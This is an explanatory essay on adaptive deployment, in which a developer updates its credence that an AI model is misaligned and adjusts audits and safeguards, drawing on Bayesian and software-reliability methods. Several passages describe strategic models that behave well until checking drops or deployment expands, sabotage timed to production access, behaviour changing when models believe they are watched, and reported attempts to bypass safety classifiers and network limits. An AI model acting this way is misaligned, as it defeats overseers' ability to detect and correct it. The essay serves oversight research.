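# Adaptive deployment: adjusting safeguards as evidence about an AI model's alignment accumulates

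## What an adaptive deployment rule decides

In adaptive deployment, a developer uses an AI model under safeguards while its alignment is in doubt. The developer regularly updates its estimate of the probability that the model is misaligned, and tightens or relaxes the safeguards as that estimate changes. The method matters most for models that act on their own for hours at a time, such as those that write and run code inside a company. Much of it comes from older fields, especially statistics and factory quality control.

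A misaligned model is one that would knowingly act against its developer's or user's intentions if it expected to gain by it. Misalignment is a disposition, so a model can be misaligned for months without having done anything wrong. An untrusted model is one that is capable enough to do serious harm and whose alignment nobody has established, though it may be aligned. The developer's credence is the probability it assigns, at a given moment, to the model being misaligned.

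Developers already face this situation. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it used its Claude Mythos Preview model heavily in-house for coding and data generation, and that the model had shown a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not imply a significantly higher risk of serious harm. Even if that judgement is right, someone still has to decide which safeguards suit that level of risk and what evidence would change them.

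A developer has reason not to use every safeguard, because safeguards slow or prevent useful work. An engineer who reviews the model's code before it runs has less time to write her own, and a model without network access can't do tasks that need the network. Monitors also stop work that was fine. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes its first safeguards for a long-running model as deliberately conservative and says it has been tuning them since to cut unnecessary interruptions. The developer of an untrusted model has to choose safeguards without knowing whether the model is aligned. If it knew the model was aligned, it would drop most of them, and if it knew the model was misaligned, it would probably not run it on anything important.

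### One task and the whole deployment

An adaptive deployment rule sets in advance how a model's safeguards will change over weeks and months as the developer learns more about the model. It fixes how evidence changes the credence and how the credence changes the safeguard level, which is the package of restrictions, review and monitoring that applies to all of the model's work for a period. This is easy to confuse with deciding how to handle a single task. When a request comes in to fix a bug in a payment system, for example, a person or a piece of software has to decide which files the model may change, whether a monitor watches it work, and whether the result gets an audit, meaning a close check that takes too many resources to apply to everything. The two-level arrangement comes from research on AI control, the study of how to limit harm even from a misaligned model.

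The same event can justify different responses at the two levels. If a monitor flags a code change, it is sensible to block the change and have an engineer look, but the flag may well not justify stricter handling of the next thousand tasks. Conversely, a string of small oddities, none of them worth blocking, can together justify stricter safeguards. OpenAI found a similar problem within single long tasks, where each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. It responded by having its monitor review the whole trajectory of a task. A deployment rule is similarly based on the whole history of a model's use.

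One reason to fix the rule in advance is that people who decide after an incident often have a deadline that depends on the model. Another is that a developer can simulate a written rule, which isn't possible with case-by-case judgment, and work out how often it would tighten safeguards on an aligned model or miss a misaligned one.

### Fixed safeguards, release decisions and switching rules

The simplest alternative is to pick one set of safeguards and keep it. Staff can learn a fixed set, and no run of good behaviour by the model can loosen it. But safeguards strict enough for a misaligned model stay just as burdensome for as long as the model is in use, even if it is aligned, and looser ones stay loose even after evidence of misalignment appears.

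Another alternative is to test the model and then make a single decision to release it or hold it back. But release no longer marks the point at which a model starts doing consequential work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model that it called Model 2, but was using it heavily for coding and other agentic work. Deciding not to release the model did not settle which safeguards that internal use needed.

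A single decision also has to rest on what tests found beforehand. OpenAI's long-running model showed unwanted behaviour during limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had missed, so some evidence comes only from deployment. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access. These steps follow the outline of adaptive deployment, but OpenAI's account gives no preset threshold for either the pause or the return, so the decisions seem to have rested more on good judgement under pressure than on a rule.

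Factories have had explicit rules for a long time. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), an international standard now in its third edition, sets out how many items an inspector checks from each batch and when that number changes. Inspection starts at a normal level. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart of the standard's thresholds that names no edition, gives the following moves:

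| Current inspection | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 batches rejected out of 5 or fewer in a row | Tightened |
| Tightened | 5 batches in a row accepted | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 batches rejected | Discontinue inspection |
| Normal | A running score of good results reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 batch rejected | Normal |

According to ISO, the switches protect the consumer when quality gets worse and offer a way to save on inspection while quality stays good. A developer could copy the scheme almost word for word, with incidents in place of rejected batches. This would give it clear thresholds without requiring it to estimate a probability. However, the developer could not reproduce the situation the standard assumes, which is a continuing series of products from one producer and one production process. The level of inspection doesn't change the quality of a batch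 of bolts, but it may change how an AI model behaves.

Game theory is closer to the problem because the other party chooses what to do. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its model, two agents meet repeatedly, each can cooperate or defect in any round, and checking what the other did lowers an agent's payoff. An agent using one of the strategies checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by more than a set threshold. The agent then cooperates by default and checks each round only with probability *p*. If it finds a defection, it goes back to checking every round for the rest of the game. With *p* at 0.1, a trusting agent checks one round in ten on average, which cuts the payoff it loses to checking by nine-tenths, but any single defection has a 90% chance of going unseen.

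Strategies like this increased cooperation where checking was costly and the temptation to defect was strong. They also helped where agents sometimes defected by accident, because an unseen slip did not provoke retaliation. I would be careful about applying that last result to AI models, because an overlooked slip is harmless noise in the game but might have been the only visible sign of misalignment in a deployment. Perret and colleagues also include a strategy that cooperates until the checking drops and then defects. A misaligned model that took the deployment rule into account in this way would be a strategic model.

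Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, make a general case for re-estimating risk throughout a system's working life. They define risk as expected harm, with each possible outcome's severity weighted by its probability, and point out that it changes whenever the data, the model or the setting does. They support their method with theorems under stated assumptions and an illustrative example. Risk in this sense differs from credence about alignment, because giving a model access to a production database raises the expected harm at once, even if the developer has learned nothing new about the model's alignment. Their method also attributes risk to datasets, hardware and models, so it puts a model that makes mistakes and a model that chooses badly in the same category.

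### Unreliable models and misaligned models

An incident is an observed action that the developer would not have approved, whatever its cause. For example, if a model deletes a database table that it should have left alone, the log can look the same whether the model misread the instruction or understood it and deleted the table anyway.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake as a system causing harm without realising it. For example, an AI that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include trained-in biases and harm that the model doesn't try to hide, so their misalignment covers much more than plotting.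 They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work well for mistakes because there is no adversary.

Testing can establish an error rate because the rate doesn't change while the developer measures it. Suppose a coding model introduces a serious bug in 1 task out of 100, independently from task to task, and the developer catches every bug. The chance of 1,000 clean tasks in a row is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean run almost rules out a rate that high. If the rate were 1 in 500, the chance of 1,000 clean tasks would be about 13.5%, and the chance of 2,000 would be about 1.8%. The developer can therefore calculate how many tasks to check to reach a given level of confidence.

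None of this applies to a model that chooses when to misbehave. A misaligned model might do 1,000 bug fixes properly because it had nothing to gain from misbehaving on any of them, in which case the clean run was about as likely as it would have been from an aligned model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, makes the same point about Anthropic's own argument. The report's central claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without detection. Many of its later claims treat the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that the risk is low, and that inference is only as sound as the central claim.

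Unreliability is also common enough that a deployment rule has to expect it from aligned models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of releases had brought only small gains in reliability. They don't cover alignment, and their formula for consistent outcomes shows why reliability and alignment need separate treatment. For each task, they compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, regardless of why it succeeds or fails.

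Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do try to get at the pattern behind failures. They generally run the same problem at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that repeated runs of a model share, and variance is the error that differs between runs. Variance as a share of the total error ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems that models fix with tools, variance made up a larger share of the error when models took more actions, as it did when they reasoned longer on science questions. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Larger models failed more consistently on easy questions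 and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

That is some reason to think a typical incident is an accident, at least for models like those measured, which date from 2025. It doesn't help much with a particular model, because a consistent error can come from ignorance. And a model that acted on a misaligned goal once in 10,000 tasks, when the opportunity was good, would most likely show no sign of it in 30 runs of a benchmark problem.

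### Bayes' rule and a worked example

What a developer needs, then, is a way to let an observation count for as much as it separates the two possibilities and no more. Bayes' rule does this, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, one chance in favour for every nine against. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the model is misaligned, divided by how probable it is if the model is aligned. With *M* for misaligned, *A* for aligned and *E* for the evidence:

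P(*M* | *E*) / P(*A* | *E*) = P(*M*) / P(*A*) × P(*E* | *M*) / P(*E* | *A*)

This comes from writing Bayes' theorem once for each possibility and dividing one equation by the other, which cancels the overall probability of the evidence. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, however alarming the observation looked. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

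Take a developer whose coding model does 1,000 tasks a week. The starting credence, which is the credence before the deployment has produced any evidence, is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. That is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic and not an estimate for any real model. The developer has three safeguard levels:

- **Light:** the model's code goes through after automatic checks, and engineers audit a small sample.
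- **Medium:** engineers audit much more of the work, and the model loses its riskiest permissions.
- **Pause:** the model does no tasks.

Now suppose the model edits a file outside its assigned folder. Say the chance of seeing at least one such incident in a given week is 30% if the model is misaligned and 10% if it is aligned but careless. The likelihood ratio is 3, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a credence of 25%. If the week passes without such an incident, the ratio is 70% divided by 90%, or about 0.78, and the credence falls from 10% to about 8%, a much smaller change than the incident causes.

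Among 100 developers in this position, 10 would have a misaligned model. In that week, 3 of those 10 would see the incident, and so would 9 of the other 90. If all 12 tightened their safeguards, 9 of those tightenings would be false alarms, meaning that evidence from an aligned model triggered them. Tightening can still be the right choice, since a 25% chance of misalignment may well justify medium safeguards. But a developer who treats every incident as proof of misalignment will usually be wrong.

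The 30% and the 10% are invented, and estimating such numbers is the hard part in practice. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how deployment evidence can inform a risk judgement without explicit numbers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. METR also treated some of the misbehaviour seen in testing as weak evidence of misaligned goals, which amounts to a likelihood ratio a little above 1.

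But METR also noted that Anthropic never gave even a rough sense of how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with dangerous misaligned goals. METR classed this as a minor issue, which it probably was for METR's overall conclusion. It is a serious gap for a deployment rule, because the likelihood ratio is calculated from those frequencies, and without them there is no way to determine how much an incident should change the credence.

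## Setting the starting credence and the scale of first use

A developer can use Bayes' rule to revise its credence that a model is aligned, but it needs a starting credence. It also has to decide how much work to give the model before there is any evidence from deployment. The less confident it is that the model is aligned, the more reason it has to start on a small scale.

### Where a starting credence comes from

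Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed, sets out most of the evidence a developer could have at this stage. It begins with what it calls prior expectations, which are reasons to think that any model trained by Anthropic's current methods is unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently.

One reason is experience with earlier models. People had used Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessors widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, and Anthropic would have expected warning signs if any of them had been pursuing such goals. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is similar enough in training and capabilities for that record to be evidence about it. It limits this argument to cases where the earlier model was not dramatically less capable and people had searched hard for problems.

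Training history is another source of evidence, because a developer can check whether training rewarded anything like gathering power or resources. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the code for its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model earns rewards during training, and had it score each one from 0 to 100 for how strongly it encouraged such behaviour. Excluding a few environments where the grader failed to run, none scored above 18. This is fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic used one of its own earlier models as the grader and had no precise definition of the property it wanted to check.

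The company's researchers have also tried to make misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. When they used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, the model readily revealed it until they also trained it not to. If misalignment is hard to create deliberately, it is probably less likely to arise by accident, though most of these experiments used models less capable than Opus 4.6.

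Tests of Opus 4.6 itself also included simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of pilot use and testing by outsiders. They found no evidence of dangerous goals that the model pursued consistently. Anthropic doesn't think any one strand of its argument is enough. It also concedes that a misaligned model could decide that it must not get caught, and so avoid detectable misbehavior through many months of public use. It considers this very unlikely for current models, because it would expect less careful models to have failed visibly first.

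A developer should not treat these strands of evidence as independent, because a blind spot in its methods for finding misalignment would make earlier models appear aligned and let the new model pass its tests. It also has to avoid counting evidence twice, so a test result used to set the starting credence cannot be used again as evidence from the deployment.

An assessor still has to turn all this into a starting credence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that some uncertainty about any safety claim is inevitable, so expert judgement will keep an important role. Zhao, Salako and colleagues offer a more disciplined way to begin in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The assessor asks what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned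 out to be sound after long use, and then allows for doubts about the data. Doing this is much harder for AI models, because there are few comparable ones and nobody has established which of them were aligned.

The chance that the safety argument is itself wrong often matters more than its conclusion. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher, gave an example in a workshop talk. In Strigini (2025), an analysis puts the probability of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100:

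0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The overall probability is about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. *How to reason about Risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima to illustrate that such doubts are reasonable even after thorough and costly checks. A developer whose analysis implies a credence of 0.01% should therefore ask how likely the analysis is to be wrong, and what its credence would be in that case.

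### Why developers publish words

Developers' published risk ratings are not precise enough for a deployment rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates overall alignment risk as "very low". The company argues mainly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no worrying new alignment properties.

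Anthropic's risk rating can evidently stay at "very low" for some time while the risk rises. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the fuller rating as very low but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had rated Claude Opus 4.8 the same way, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models.

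These ratings also measure risk, not credence, and good safeguards could keep the risk very low even if the developer's credence was fairly high. Before picking a number, the developer has to decide whether its credence is about a model that knowingly acts against its intentions or about a model with aims of its own, which would worry most people more. Monitoring of Opus 5 inside Anthropic caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, and the first description would cover a model that made them knowingly.

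The starting number greatly affects how much evidence a developer needs before it tightens safeguards. Suppose one developer takes "very low" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, and both will tighten safeguards when their credence passes 10%. Each then sees a series of independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first developer reaches about 14% after one incident and tightens, while the second is still at 7.5% after four incidents and tightens only after the fifth.

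One reason to prefer words to numbers may be that there is no agreed way to add up such different kinds of evidence. Strigini (2023) gives another reason, which is that people may accept that "safe" only means a low probability of accidents, but many, including many experts, are uneasy about treating their uncertainty over that probability as a probability too. He wonders whether keeping the two apart might protect the process from some forms of corruption. That is plausible, since a developer with a published threshold of 5% would have a reason to report 4%. But a deployment rule based on credence needs a number, which a developer can keep for its own use without publishing it.

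### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer that cannot defend an exact number may still be able to defend a rougher statement, such as 50% confidence that a model fails seriously in at most 1 task in 10,000. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for drawing the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the few prior beliefs an assessor can justify. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced it in 2011.

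Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every range of possible failure rates. Zhao and colleagues object that people often choose these probabilities for mathematical convenience, and so add assumptions that nobody can justify. The assumptions do little harm when there is plenty of data, but a system with few or no failures provides so little data that they can strongly affect the answer.

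The conservative method needs only a target failure rate ε, the confidence θ that the system meets it, and a less demanding bound *b* that the system must satisfy. It then works as follows:

1. The assessor writes down the belief that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies somewhere above ε.
2. The assessor considers every probability distribution that fits this belief. There are infinitely many, because the belief leaves open how the probability is spread on either side of ε.
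3. From these, the assessor picks the distribution that makes a clean record least reassuring. It puts all of θ at exactly ε, the worst failure rate that still meets the target. It puts the rest at *b* (strictly, just above it), because an unacceptable system with that rate is the one most likely to produce a clean record.
4. The assessor applies Bayes' rule to these two possibilities.

If the runs are independent, a system with failure rate *x* gets through *n* of them without failure with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ. The worst-case confidence that the failure rate is within *b* is therefore:

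θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

If θ = 0.5, ε = 0.0001 and *b* = 0.001, then after 1,000 clean runs (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.905 and (1 − *b*)ⁿ is about 0.368, so the confidence is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.368), or about 71%. After 3,000 clean runs, the two figures are about 0.741 and 0.050, and the confidence is about 94%.

The starting belief has a large effect on how much testing this takes. To reach 95% confidence with the same ε and *b*, a developer needs about 5,710 clean runs if it starts at 10%, 3,270 if it starts at 50%, and 830 if it starts at 90%. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes a similar effect for self-driving cars. A standard calculation without prior beliefs requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as the average American driver.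 An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than that would need 69 million miles, about a quarter of the distance, but the prior evidence has to be good enough to support that 90%.

A single failure can greatly reduce confidence. To allow for failures, Zhao and colleagues assume that no system of that kind could have a failure rate below a certain limit. If that limit is 1 in a million and the model in the example fails once in 3,000 runs, the worst-case confidence falls from 94% to about 2%. This is because the most pessimistic assumption is now that a model meeting the target would fail only once in a million runs, so the observed failure would be very unlikely for such a model. Getting back to 94% would take about 9,600 runs in total with no further failure.

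### Clean runs that prove little

The calculation so far assumes that runs are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine the case where an assessor doubts this assumption. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability λ that a run fails if the previous run failed. If λ equals the overall failure rate, the runs are independent. If λ is higher, the runs are positively correlated, so failures cluster together, separated by long stretches without failures.

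Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the runs are positively correlated, and leave negative correlation aside, since it makes almost no difference when there are no failures. As long as φ is no more than 1 − θ, the worst case becomes:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ + φ(1 − *b*)]

The last term stands for an unacceptable system whose runs all turn out the same way. It produces a clean record with probability 1 − *b* whether there are ten runs or ten thousand, so more runs do nothing to rule it out. With the numbers from before and a φ of just 5%, the results are:

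| Clean runs | Confidence if runs are certainly independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 68% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 58% |

After about 23,000 clean runs, the developer's credence in the last column is back at 50%. Even a system as reliable as the assessor hoped for, failing once in 10,000 runs, has only about a 14% chance of getting through 20,000 without a failure. Past a certain point, a longer clean record therefore makes it more likely that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao mention inputs that happened to be easy, a procedure that never generates the inputs on which the software fails, and checks that miss failures. They advise assessors to look for other evidence that rules out these problems, because more clean runs can't do so.

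The decline occurs only if ε is above zero. If the system might have no faults, the assessor would expect a good one to keep a clean record indefinitely, and confidence levels off at θ / [θ + (1 − *b*)φ], about 91% here. Salako and Zhao think it reasonable to assume that a simple reactor protection system might have no faults, but not that the machine-learning software in a self-driving car might. The assumption would be at least as hard to defend for a large AI model.

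An assessor therefore needs a fair amount of confidence before testing starts, or the testing may be futile. A few failures can help, because a record with both failures and successes shows that the runs did not all have to turn out the same way. Confidence in the bound can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of clean runs needed. But if the assessor's initial doubts were too strong (φ was at least as large as θ) and the failures are few and isolated, the worst-case confidence is zero, however many clean runs follow.

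### Incomplete records and new conditions

Real deployment records are often less detailed than these calculations assume. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. They show that an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can still make dangerously optimistic claims. An AI model's incident log would be similarly coarse if it counted a monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed sabotage.

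Conditions also change during a deployment. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car with a clean winter record that starts driving in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets its target failure rate in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios reduce the number of clean summer scenarios needed by only about 120. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from winter raises the worst-case confidence from 84% to 90%, but further winter scenarios hardly help.

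A developer faces a similar problem when it moves a model from writing tests to managing servers, and it should probably expect a similarly steep discount. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. Zhao and colleagues cover new versions of a car's software, but they assume a prior belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. Anthropic relied on a similar belief when it judged Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5. Such a belief needs its own support, and thezvi's point that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques is a reason to doubt it for AI models in general. In that case, the risk can keep rising from one model to the next while the record stays clean.

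### Starting small and expanding

All of these methods need a record of use, which creates a circular problem. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes this problem for cars. A company can only become confident that its car is safe by putting it on the road in large numbers, but it can't justify doing that until it is confident. In the paper's example, a developer collects 100 million miles of road data to build its simulations. A dangerous event that happens once in 100 million miles on average has about a 37% chance of not appearing in that data. There may be many different events that rare, and a large fleet will keep meeting ones that nobody prepared for.

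Under Koopman and Wagner's "positive trust balance" approach, a company can deploy a self-driving car when it reasonably expects the car to be safe, even if it is still quite uncertain, provided it commits to reducing that uncertainty afterwards. The approach requires as much testing as is practicable before deployment, sound engineering, close monitoring in use and a strong safety culture. The monitoring has to cover near misses, because a company that waited for a clear trend in fatal crashes would learn too late. Koopman and Wagner also warn against using the promise of later updates to justify a low initial standard. Small pilot deployments fit the approach, but Koopman and Wagner don't give a formula for how small a pilot should be or how fast it can grow.

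Conservative Bayesian inference can supply a starting credence if the assessor asks how likely the model is to get through a planned period of work without a serious failure. A developer planning next month's work cares more about that probability than about the exact failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out its worst-case value, including for systems that have already failed a few times. The paper points out that the most pessimistic prior for a claim about future runs differs from the one for a claim about the failure rate, so a developer can't use a single cautious calculation for both.

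Bishop and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to control how fast a fleet grows. In the simplest version, the assessor has some confidence that the system will never cause a mishap through its own design, and knows nothing about its failure rate if that is wrong. The worst case is then a failure rate low enough to have survived so far but high enough to cause trouble soon. From this they calculate a confidence horizon, the amount of further use for which the chance of no mishap stays above a chosen level. It grows in proportion to the clean use so far. For a 95% chance of no mishap, their figures give the following horizons after 1,000 clean tasks:

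| Initial confidence that the system cannot fail | Further tasks within the horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 75% | 600 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 88% | 2,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |

A developer could start with a small pilot, extend it as far as the horizon allows, and recalculate the horizon after each period without a mishap. The pilot has no earlier record to support it, so confidence from before deployment has to justify it. Nobody could claim that ordinary self-driving cars are perfect, so Bishop and colleagues use the method for them as an approximation over a short early period. In their example, the company accepts a 10% chance of a mishap during the trial, and its prior confidence allows three times as much further driving as it has already done. It runs one car for a month, then three, then nine.

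Growth shortens the horizon because more cars share the same allowance. If a clean record supports five times as much further use, a fleet of constant size has a horizon of five years after one clean year. A fleet growing steadily from nothing has about a year and five months. In another example, Bishop and colleagues follow five vehicles through two years of pilot use. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to 10 months before it recovers. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it from falling below 15.4 months. A developer whose staff are rapidly giving a model more work could use the same calculation to limit tasks per week.

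### A model that chooses when to fail

All these methods assume a system that doesn't choose when to fail. A misaligned model might choose when to fail, so θ, which is confidence about a failure rate, cannot be used as one minus the credence.

How much clean tasks should lower the developer's credence that the model is misaligned depends on when a misaligned model would commit sabotage. Suppose the developer starts at 10%, an aligned model never commits serious sabotage, a misaligned one does so in 1 task in 1,000 whatever the circumstances, and the developer would always notice. After 3,000 clean tasks, the credence falls to about 0.6%. If a misaligned model would instead wait for access to production systems, and none of the 3,000 tasks provides it, the credence stays at 10%. If the developer thinks these two kinds of misaligned model are equally likely, the credence falls to about 5.5%,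 and more clean tasks without that access can't bring it below about 5.3%.

Salako and Zhao's correlated system comes closest to a strategic AI model, since its record also stays clean for reasons unrelated to safety. But they treat the correlation as a fixed property of the software, unaffected by what the assessor does, whereas a strategic AI model could change its behaviour because its deployment was expanded. Bishop and colleagues' formula would count the AI model's good behaviour in the pilot as support for a larger deployment, even though it may behave well only until the deployment expands.

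The confidence horizon is still useful for judging the risk of accidents, and for deciding whether to give a model more tasks of a kind it already does under the same permissions. It is a poor basis for granting new permissions, because these change what a misaligned model could gain by acting. Whether a developer can learn anything by raising the stakes gradually depends on how a strategic model would respond. Starting small limits the damage whatever the model intends, because a model that can only edit test files can't do much harm.

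## Deciding which observations count and how much

Once a deployment starts, the developer has thousands of finished tasks, some audits and test results, and occasional incidents. The likelihood ratio for each observation depends on how often misaligned and aligned models produce it. The developer can usually estimate the frequency for aligned models from earlier models that did similar work, provided those models were aligned. The frequency for misaligned models is harder to estimate because nobody has a collection of models that became misaligned by accident, and models that researchers made misaligned on purpose may misbehave in different ways. The developer therefore has to assume how a misaligned model would behave, write the assumption down, and check how much the answer changes under other assumptions.

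### Ordinary tasks without incident

Suppose a model does 1,000 tasks in a week. A misaligned model would do something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000, and the developer would notice half of these acts. An aligned model would never commit them. Each task by a misaligned model then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a harmful act that the developer sees. The chance that the developer sees none in a week is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%, compared with 100% for an aligned model. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.61, so one clean week lowers the developer's credence that the model is misaligned from 10% to about 6.3%, and a second lowers it to 3.9%.

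If *h* is the rate of harmful acts, *d* is the share that the developer notices and *n* is the number of tasks, then:

likelihood ratio of a clean record = (1 − *hd*)ⁿ

The result depends heavily on *h*, which the developer can't observe. With *d* still at one half, a credence of 10% changes as follows:

| Harmful acts by a misaligned model | After 1 clean week | After 2 clean weeks | After a clean year |
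|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 6.3% | 3.9% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | 9.96% | 9.91% | 7.9% |

A developer that doesn't know which row applies should average the chances of a clean record across the rows. If it gives the first and last rows equal weight, a clean year brings the credence to about 4.1%. Averaging the rates first would be a mistake, because it would give about 1 harmful act in 2,000 tasks and a credence near zero after a year, even though a clean year is only weak evidence against a model that rarely acts harmfully.

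The developer should also count only the tasks on which a misaligned model could have done harm and had some reason to, and use the rate for those tasks. This excludes tasks such as correcting the spelling in documentation.

Some harm also takes time to appear. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studies this problem in fraud detection, where a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer complains weeks later. The paper calls this delay a blind period and scores the available evidence on completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness, using a dataset of about 590,000 transactions. By day 60 of a simulated blind period, the overall score was 0.42 when the fraud pattern had stayed the same and 0.24 when it had changed.

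A flaw in code can similarly go unnoticed until somebody uses the affected feature. Suppose the developer notices 10% of harmful acts within the week and another 40% over the next two months. A clean week then lowers its credence that the model is misaligned from 10% to only 9.1%. The credence falls to 6.3% after two more months in which nothing from that week comes to light, so using 6.3% at the end of the week would count evidence the developer doesn't have yet.

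### Audits

An audit raises the share of harmful acts that the developer notices, so a clean audit is stronger evidence of alignment than a clean task that nobody checked closely. How much stronger depends on which tasks the developer audits. Suppose audits catch 90% of harmful acts, and the developer audits 100 of the week's 1,000 tasks at random. If a misaligned model would commit one harmful act a week on average, a clean week lowers the developer's credence that the model is misaligned from 10% to 6.1%, only slightly below the 6.3% it would reach without audits. Now suppose the harmful acts could occur only in the 100 tasks that involve passwords or live systems. The credence falls to 4.3% if the developer audits exactly those tasks, but only to 6.3%, the same as without audits, if it audits 100 others.

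The developer can estimate what share of harmful acts an audit catches by giving auditors work with known flaws and counting how many they find. This estimate is likely to be too high, because the people who plant the flaws and the people who look for them tend to think of the same ones. A second audit by the same method is not independent of the first, because it tends to miss the same flaws. Two independent audits that each miss 10% of harmful acts would together miss 1%, but two audits that use the same checklist will both miss any kind of flaw it leaves out.

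Models may also behave differently when the context suggests they will be checked. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports on an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues with ten mostly older models. The researchers gave each model everyday dilemmas and a rule that required it to set aside a value such as sympathy. Compliance with the rule differed between prompts that mentioned possible monitoring and prompts that ruled it out, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The models were choosing between two written options, so the gap may be a different size in real work. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing tasks for audit at random after the model has finished them, so that the model can't predict which tasks will be audited.

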